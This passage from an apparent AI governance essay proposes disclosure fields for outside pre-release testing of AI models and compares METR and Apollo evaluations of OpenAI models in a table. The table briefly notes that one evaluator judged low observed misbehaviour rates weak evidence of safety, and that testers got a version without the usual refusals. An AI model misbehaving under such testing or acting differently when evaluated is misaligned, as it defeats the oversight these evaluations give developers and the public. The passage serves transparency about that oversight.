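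- **Evaluator hours:** how many hours the evaluator's staff worked on the model.
- **Access level:** what the evaluator could do with the model and what information the developer gave it, on a common scale such as Charnock and colleagues' three levels.
- **Checkpoint tested:** which version the evaluator used for its main results, and how it differed from the released one.
- **Approver:** the role of the person or body that approved the release.
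- **Unresolved objections:** any disagreement from staff or evaluators that remained at the time of the decision, or an explicit statement that there was none.

The dates allow outsiders to calculate review time and external testing time, and to adjust for trends. The hours, access level and checkpoint would show how much relevant testing the evaluator could do in that time. The approver and the objections cover the part of the decision outsiders know least about.

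Three recent evaluations of OpenAI models show how much of this the published accounts of outside testing already include.

| Field | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Detailed log | No start date or duration | Three days, no dates |
| Evaluator hours | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Access level | Requests, visible reasoning, answers from OpenAI | The same, plus a version without the usual refusals | Visible reasoning for two days |
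| Checkpoint tested | Final, possibly affected by a bug | Final | Near-final |
| Approver | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Unresolved objections | Possible errors listed | Time horizon not considered robust | Low misbehaviour rates not considered strong evidence |

METR's report on Sol describes better access than its report on Codex-Max but doesn't give the dates, so an outsider can tell that METR had deeper access to Sol, but not whether it had more time. The evaluators' reservations also don't show whether anyone thought OpenAI should have delayed the release, so they are not quite the same as unresolved objections.

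Developers should fill in the fields for every release, including minor updates and models that no outsider tested. If they leave the external testing field blank instead of entering zero, readers can't tell whether no outsider tested the model or the developer didn't report the testing.
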